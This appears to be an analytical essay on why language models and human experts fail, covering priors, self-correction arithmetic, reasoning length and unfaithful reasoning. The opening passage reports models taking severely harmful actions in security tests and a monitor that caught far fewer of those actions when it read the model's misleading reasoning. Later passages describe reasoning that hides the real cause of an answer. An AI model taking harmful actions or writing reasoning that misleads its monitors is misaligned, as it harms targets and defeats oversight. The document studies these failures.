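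The results for newer models support the same conclusion. In simulated versions of the exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Four older models did so in 21% to 39% of runs, and two newer ones, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The absolute rates mean little because the test was designed to provoke such behaviour, and any model that thought it was in a simulation was correct.

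The closest human parallel may be escalation of commitment, in which people persist with a course they have already chosen. Kraishan tested models on short management scenarios and found no reliable sign of it, but those scenarios did not involve hundreds of earlier steps. The incidents do not pass the direction test either, since nobody has put human security specialists in the same position.

Written reasoning can also mislead whoever reads it. An automated monitor flagged about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not. The company's investigators had a similar problem in July, when they attributed the attacks to the models' belief that the targets were simulated. In September they wrote that they had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

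These cases cannot show how common such behaviour is. Anthropic found the first three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and the fourth in a set of records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity. Most of those runs probably never gave a model the opportunity to behave this way.

### Problems on which specialists were stuck

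The strongest models have done extremely well on mathematics problems that had resisted every familiar method, which suggests that greater capability does not generally make models rigid. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by djbinder on LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

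This record is also selective. In October 2026 OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems its model had tried, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. But unlike most collections of medical errors, this record includes the number of attempts, and hindsight does not affect whether a proof is correct.

The results show that strong models can get past points where specialists were stuck, but they don't show that the models succeed because they lack specialists' habits. Such habits could hold mathematicians back if they expect a statement to be true, spend years trying to prove it, and never look hard enough for a counterexample. If this explained the models' success, counterexamples should be unusually common among AI results. But in djbinder's analysis of the top 300 problems, they made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over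 the past decade. Wider knowledge and far more attempts may explain more of the models' success.

The best-documented case of a machine exposing specialists' habits is in the board game Go. In a 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, DeepMind's program AlphaGo made a move that it estimated a human would choose one time in ten thousand, and went on to win the game. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that after such programs appeared, professionals played better and tried new moves more often. Some of this was probably imitation of the programs, but it suggests that both custom and lack of ability had been holding players back. AlphaGo improved mainly by playing against itself, whereas a language model learns first from what people have written and so may pick up specialists'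 habits along with their knowledge.

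## Explanations of the failures and where the analogy breaks down

A language model and a person may make the same mistake for different reasons. Two short calculations, one about priors and one about rechecking, show how much of the resemblance could arise without human-like psychology.

### When keeping the familiar answer is right

Suppose that a familiar answer is right in 99 of every 100 cases that look like the present one, so the odds in its favour are 99 to 1. Then some evidence turns up that is 500 times likelier if a rival answer is right. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for combining the two, comes down to a division:

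odds for the familiar answer afterwards = odds beforehand ÷ strength of the evidence

Dividing the familiar answer's prior odds of 99 to 1 by the evidence's strength of 500 gives about 0.2, so the rival should now be favored by about 5 to 1. A reasoner who notices the evidence but counts its strength as only √500, or about 22, over-relies on the prior and still favors the familiar answer by about 4.4 to 1. If the evidence really had a strength of only 20, the familiar answer would still be favored by about 5 to 1, and keeping it would be correct.

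A sound prior still produces errors. With evidence of strength 20, the familiar answer is wrong in about one case in six, and nobody could do better without more information. A perfect reasoner would score zero on a test made up only of those exceptions.

Tests with altered problems mostly avoid this difficulty, because a careful person can see the decisive detail plainly, but a model may not. The small open model that Vo and colleagues examined could tell five plain rectangles from four only 66% of the time. If it erred equally often in both directions, its impression of a fifth object was evidence with a strength of about 2 (66 ÷ 34), far too weak to overturn a firm expectation that dogs have four legs. Even the classifier trained on the model's image component, which was right 95% of the time, supplied evidence with a strength of 19, so "four" would still have been the better guess if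 the prior odds favored it 99 to 1. Poor vision may therefore explain part of what looks like a stubborn prior.

Two faults can also lead to the same wrong answer. A reasoner who counts the evidence in full but starts from exaggerated odds of about 2,200 to 1 also ends up at 4.4 to 1. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to vary the strength of the evidence. Making it four times stronger should cut the odds to a quarter for the reasoner with the exaggerated prior, but only to a half for the one who undercounts evidence. The medical pairs and the altered pictures were not designed to measure this, so they cannot show which fault the models have.

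### Errors that come from predicting text

Training a model to predict text could produce either fault. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues argue that to understand a language model's errors, we should ask what problem its training shaped it to solve. A model trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant.

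One of their tasks was a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The letters fully determine the answer, so a perfect decoder would not need to consider which words are likely. But GPT-4 may have often misread letters, in which case it would be sensible to lean towards likely words.

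In 2024 the same researchers repeated the tests on OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Training the model to reason had reduced the bias toward likely text but had not removed it. o1 did much better than earlier models on many tasks, but it was still more accurate when the answer was likely text, and it used fewer reasoning tokens in those cases.

This account explains Memo Trap well, since a famous phrase makes its usual ending very likely. It partly resembles the explanation for the baseball fans, who thought of "home" readily because they had met it so often. But a person's expectations come from what happens to them as well as what they read, while a language model's come mainly from what people write down. People write about plane crashes far more often than about safe landings, so a model could have a misleading prior about how often planes crash when a pilot would not.

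### How rechecking can spoil good answers

Deliberation may also do harm simply because a model that is usually right has many right answers to spoil and few wrong ones to correct. Suppose that every time a model rechecks its answers, it spoils 2% of the right ones and corrects 10% of the wrong ones. If it first gets 950 of 1,000 easy questions right, one recheck spoils 19 answers and corrects 5. If it first gets 500 of 1,000 hard questions right, one recheck spoils 10 and corrects 50.

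| Rechecks | Accuracy on the easy task | Accuracy on the hard task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 93.6% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 92.4% | 57.5% |
| 5 | 89.5% | 65.7% |
| 20 | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Unlimited | 83.3% | 83.3% |

Accuracy on both tasks moves towards 83.3%, the level at which more thought spoils as many answers as it repairs. More thought therefore harms performance on the task the model was good at and improves it on the task it was bad at, much as attention to technique harmed experienced footballers' performance with the right foot and helped it with the left. But the calculation produces this pattern without including any automatic skill that attention could disrupt.

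Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula and tested it on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo. They measured how often each model spoiled correct answers and fixed wrong ones in a single round, then used those rates to predict its accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions were close. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same, as the formula implies. The models are old, though, and the researchers say they do not know whether the theory extends to long chains of thought.

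The example also generously assumes that the easy and hard tasks share the same rates. A model that knows a subject well probably spoils fewer of its right answers there. If it spoiled only 0.5% of them on the easy task and still repaired 10% of its wrong ones, accuracy would settle at 95.2%, and rechecking would do no harm. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, argues that the rates are specific to each combination of model, instruction and task, so nobody can measure them once and apply them everywhere.

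Reitich also calculates when a recheck repairs as many answers as it spoils. At 75% accuracy, the chance of repairing a wrong answer has to be three times the chance of spoiling a right one. At 95%, it has to be 19 times as high. If a model with 95% accuracy spoils more than about 5% of its right answers, the recheck lowers its accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

Tianzhu Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both rates in open models. These are four of the results.

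| Model | Task | Right at first | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Right after one recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | School mathematics | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes-or-no reading questions | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 88.2% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Yes-or-no reading questions | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | School mathematics | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 86.1% |

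The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. The larger model still lost accuracy because it started with many more right answers. The smaller model's gain probably owes much to the test's settings, since Meta reported a score of well over 80% for it on the same mathematics problems. Among 28 models, rechecking once lowered accuracy on the reading questions for 20 and on the mathematics problems for 10. Five different instructions to reconsider all lowered average accuracy on the reading questions, and a neutral one lowered it the least.

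### People recheck better

The same arithmetic applies to people, though their rates may be better. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had people and five models answer questions, then review their answers and change them if they wished. On a multiple-choice task about mathematical reasoning, people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while no model's changed by more than about 1.5 percentage points. On a task that involved guessing a film's rating from a review, people's second guesses were better than their first, while all five models' were worse.

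The participants were crowdworkers rather than experts, and the second prompt asked for agreement or disagreement with the earlier answer, which may have pushed models to change it needlessly. A neutral version of the film prompt reduced the harm but did not remove it. Even so, anyone predicting the models' behaviour from these people's would have wrongly expected an improvement.

Tao and colleagues explain this by saying that a second look without new information cannot reduce a model's uncertainty. That can't be the whole explanation, because the people received no new information either, and neither did the DeepSeek model in the table above, which gained 6.5 points. A second look can reveal something in the question that was missed the first time.

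In another part of the study, the researchers told the models which of their multiple-choice answers were wrong. Random guessing among the three remaining options would correct 33% of these errors. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, but Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only 17%. These two must have kept returning to their first answer or choosing another tempting wrong one. Their problem looks more like overreliance on a prior than excess deliberation, although it appeared during a recheck.

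### Doubts inside a chain of thought

A reasoning model often rechecks its work within a single answer, usually starting with the word "wait". *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tests whether the word follows real mistakes. The researchers inserted errors into some passages of reasoning and left others unchanged. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, the model wrote "wait" after 73.7% of the passages with an error and 25.4% of those without. Before this training, the figures were 47.1% and 19.9%.

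Training made the model better at detecting errors but also more likely to raise false alarms. The share of alarms that are false depends on how common errors are. If 50 of 1,000 passages contained an error, the trained model would write "wait" after about 37 of those 50 and about 241 of the other 950, so nearly seven in eight alarms would be false.

A false alarm need not make the answer worse. Hu and colleagues cite research in which models' reflection mostly confirmed the answer they already had. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) stopped a model with 1.5 billion parameters from writing "wait", "however" and similar words. Its answers to mathematics problems became about 1,000 tokens shorter and hardly less accurate. They also found that inserting a single "wait" made another "wait" about 100 times more likely over the next 20 tokens. Such doubts can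 multiply without any new reason, which suggests that much of the extra length is wasted.

When longer reasoning lowers accuracy, the model's most common answer may still be improving. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained small models to write answers of different average lengths. On one set of competition problems, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% when its answers averaged about 6,600 tokens and 19.5% when they averaged over 12,000. In general, as answers grew longer, a model's most common answer across many attempts was right on more problems, but single attempts differed from it more often.

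*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) similarly argues that even if a model is more likely to spoil a right answer than fix a wrong one when it rechecks its work, a vote among several runs can still come out right, because right answers match one another and wrong ones usually don't. A golfer who overthinks a putt can't correct the error this way, because he gets only one attempt.

### Errors that build up with each step

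Another group of theories explains why reasoning might have a best length. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, consider a problem that requires *T* additions, which a model solves in *N* steps. At each step, the model must pick out the right part of the problem and then solve it. In their simplest version, leaving out a constant, the chance of a correct final answer is:

accuracy = [(1 − *T*/*C*) × (1 − *T*/(*N* × *M*))]<sup>*N*</sup>

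Here *M* measures the model's capability, and *C* is the hardest problem its training has prepared it for. The first bracketed term is the chance of picking the right part, and the second is the chance of solving it. More steps make each part easier but give the model more opportunities to go wrong.

For a problem with 10 additions, a capability of 20, and a 2% chance of picking the wrong part at each step, the formula gives 49% accuracy with one step, 54% with three and 44% with sixteen. With the capability doubled to 40, accuracy peaks at about 74% with only two steps. The theory predicts that harder problems need longer reasoning and that more capable models need less of it.

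The best evidence comes from very small models that Wu and colleagues trained to add numbers, because they could set how many steps these models took. On problems with 24 additions, one model was right 96% of the time in five steps and 68% in 24. They also tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on hard mathematics problems, where the best length fell from 14 steps for the model with 1.5 billion parameters to 4 for the one with 72 billion. That result is less secure because it rests on 30 questions per model, with 60 solutions to each, and a length that only a few solutions share can look best by luck.

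Finding a best length does not show that this theory is right, because other theories predict one too. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) also predicts that stronger models reason more briefly, but attributes this to overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training data. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) makes the same prediction using a different argument. The pattern is also not universal. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on mathematics problems was 93.3% at its best length and 44.4% in the longest tenth of its answers. Qwen3-30B-Thinking still scored 84.4% in its longest tenth, only a few points below its best. The paper suggests that DeepSeek-R1's longest answers were a sign that it was struggling, which matches the confusion account.

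In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) propose that the chance of an error grows with each step because the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, becomes less precise. They tested 12 models on tasks that require tracking a changing state exactly, such as reordering a row of items by swapping neighbours. Accuracy fell below 50% once problems needed 19 to 31 steps, depending on the model.

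The fitted error rate for GPT-4o starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each step. Under this formula, the chance of making no errors falls to half after about 22 steps. If the error rate stayed at 2%, that would take about 34 steps.

The evidence that attention is responsible is thin. By the researchers' figures, the spreading of attention they measured accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors. They attribute the rest to a related weakening of attention that they did not measure. They also say extended reasoning causes the failures, but the puzzles with more steps were longer puzzles. When they encouraged models to reason longer on the same puzzles, accuracy rose by about one percentage point. The experiment shows that long calculations are hard for models, but gives little reason to think they would do better by reasoning less.

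Both step-by-step theories treat a mistake as final, so accuracy should fall close to zero when reasoning gets very long. In the rechecking model, mistakes can be repaired and accuracy levels off. A test that forced models to reason far beyond the usual lengths could distinguish the two accounts. None of these theories depends on expertise. People in general might show either pattern too, since anyone doing a long sum by hand can slip at each line or wrongly "correct" a right answer.

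### Differences that limit the comparison

Some features of human failure have no clear equivalent in models. Liu and colleagues blamed such differences when human failures on three tasks did not carry over to models.

The cognitive load account of the expertise reversal effect relies on the limits of human working memory. Guo and colleagues liken their models' failures to those limits, but a too-small context window did not cause them. Llama 3.3 still reached about 28 steps when they cut its window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000.

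Extra material can still harm a model. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the prompt also contained material from another model, the model doing the revising broke 100. This resembles the experts' trouble with the notes under Othello's speech. But a program that already works can only get worse, so the experiment cannot show whether the same material would have helped with faulty programs.

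Worry may explain some choking under pressure in people, but it also fits models poorly. A model's situation can affect its answer only through its input, so an audience makes no difference unless the prompt reveals it. Mentioning high stakes in a prompt does not clearly harm the answer either. In 2023, Cheng Li and colleagues found that adding sentences such as "This is very important to my career" tended to improve models' answers. Research on choking is therefore a weak basis for predicting how a model will behave when a task matters.

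People and models also learn from different feedback. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The field must contain regular patterns, and the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Chess players and experienced firefighters can meet both conditions, but long-range political forecasters usually cannot, however confident they feel.

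Pre-training gives a language model feedback on every token, but the feedback is based on what somebody wrote, which may be false. Later training on mathematics and programming adds feedback about whether an answer is correct. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, a model's quick answers should be most trustworthy on problems like those, and less so in fields where nobody could check the answers during training. Training can also teach a pattern that fails later, as it may have in the security incidents Anthropic investigated. A deployed model's parameters usually stay the same between conversations, so it will not learn from such a mistake until its developers retrain it.

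Models' skills are more uneven than experts'. A person who can decode a cipher with a shift of 13 letters can decode one with any other shift, because the method is the same. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 did much better with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts. This unevenness makes it hard to say which tasks a model is expert at. A chess rating summarises a player's strength well enough for Bilalić and colleagues to measure, in standard deviations, how much a familiar idea weakened players' performance. A model's average score on a set of tests doesn't reliably predict how it will do on the next task, even a closely related one.

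A model's written reasoning may also misrepresent how it reached its answer. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to the prompt and checking whether the model's answer changes to match. If it does and the reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out part of the cause. Hu and colleagues cite several studies in which this happened often, and another in which models gave logically contradictory answers to different questions and justified each one fluently. Reasoning models mentioned such influences more often than models without reasoning, but far from reliably. In other experiments, models reached correct answers through invalid steps, and training them on corrupted reasoning did little harm to their results.

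People's reports have a similar weakness, as the chess players' eye movements showed. But with a model, researchers can delete or alter a line of reasoning and run the model again to see whether the answer changes. In the experiments with mirrored pictures, the answer mostly followed what the model had written, so the writing helped cause the error. When GPT-5 writes down the decisive symptom and then names the wrong disease, researchers can't tell from the text alone whether it weighed the symptom and judged it weak evidence or had settled on the disease before writing anything.
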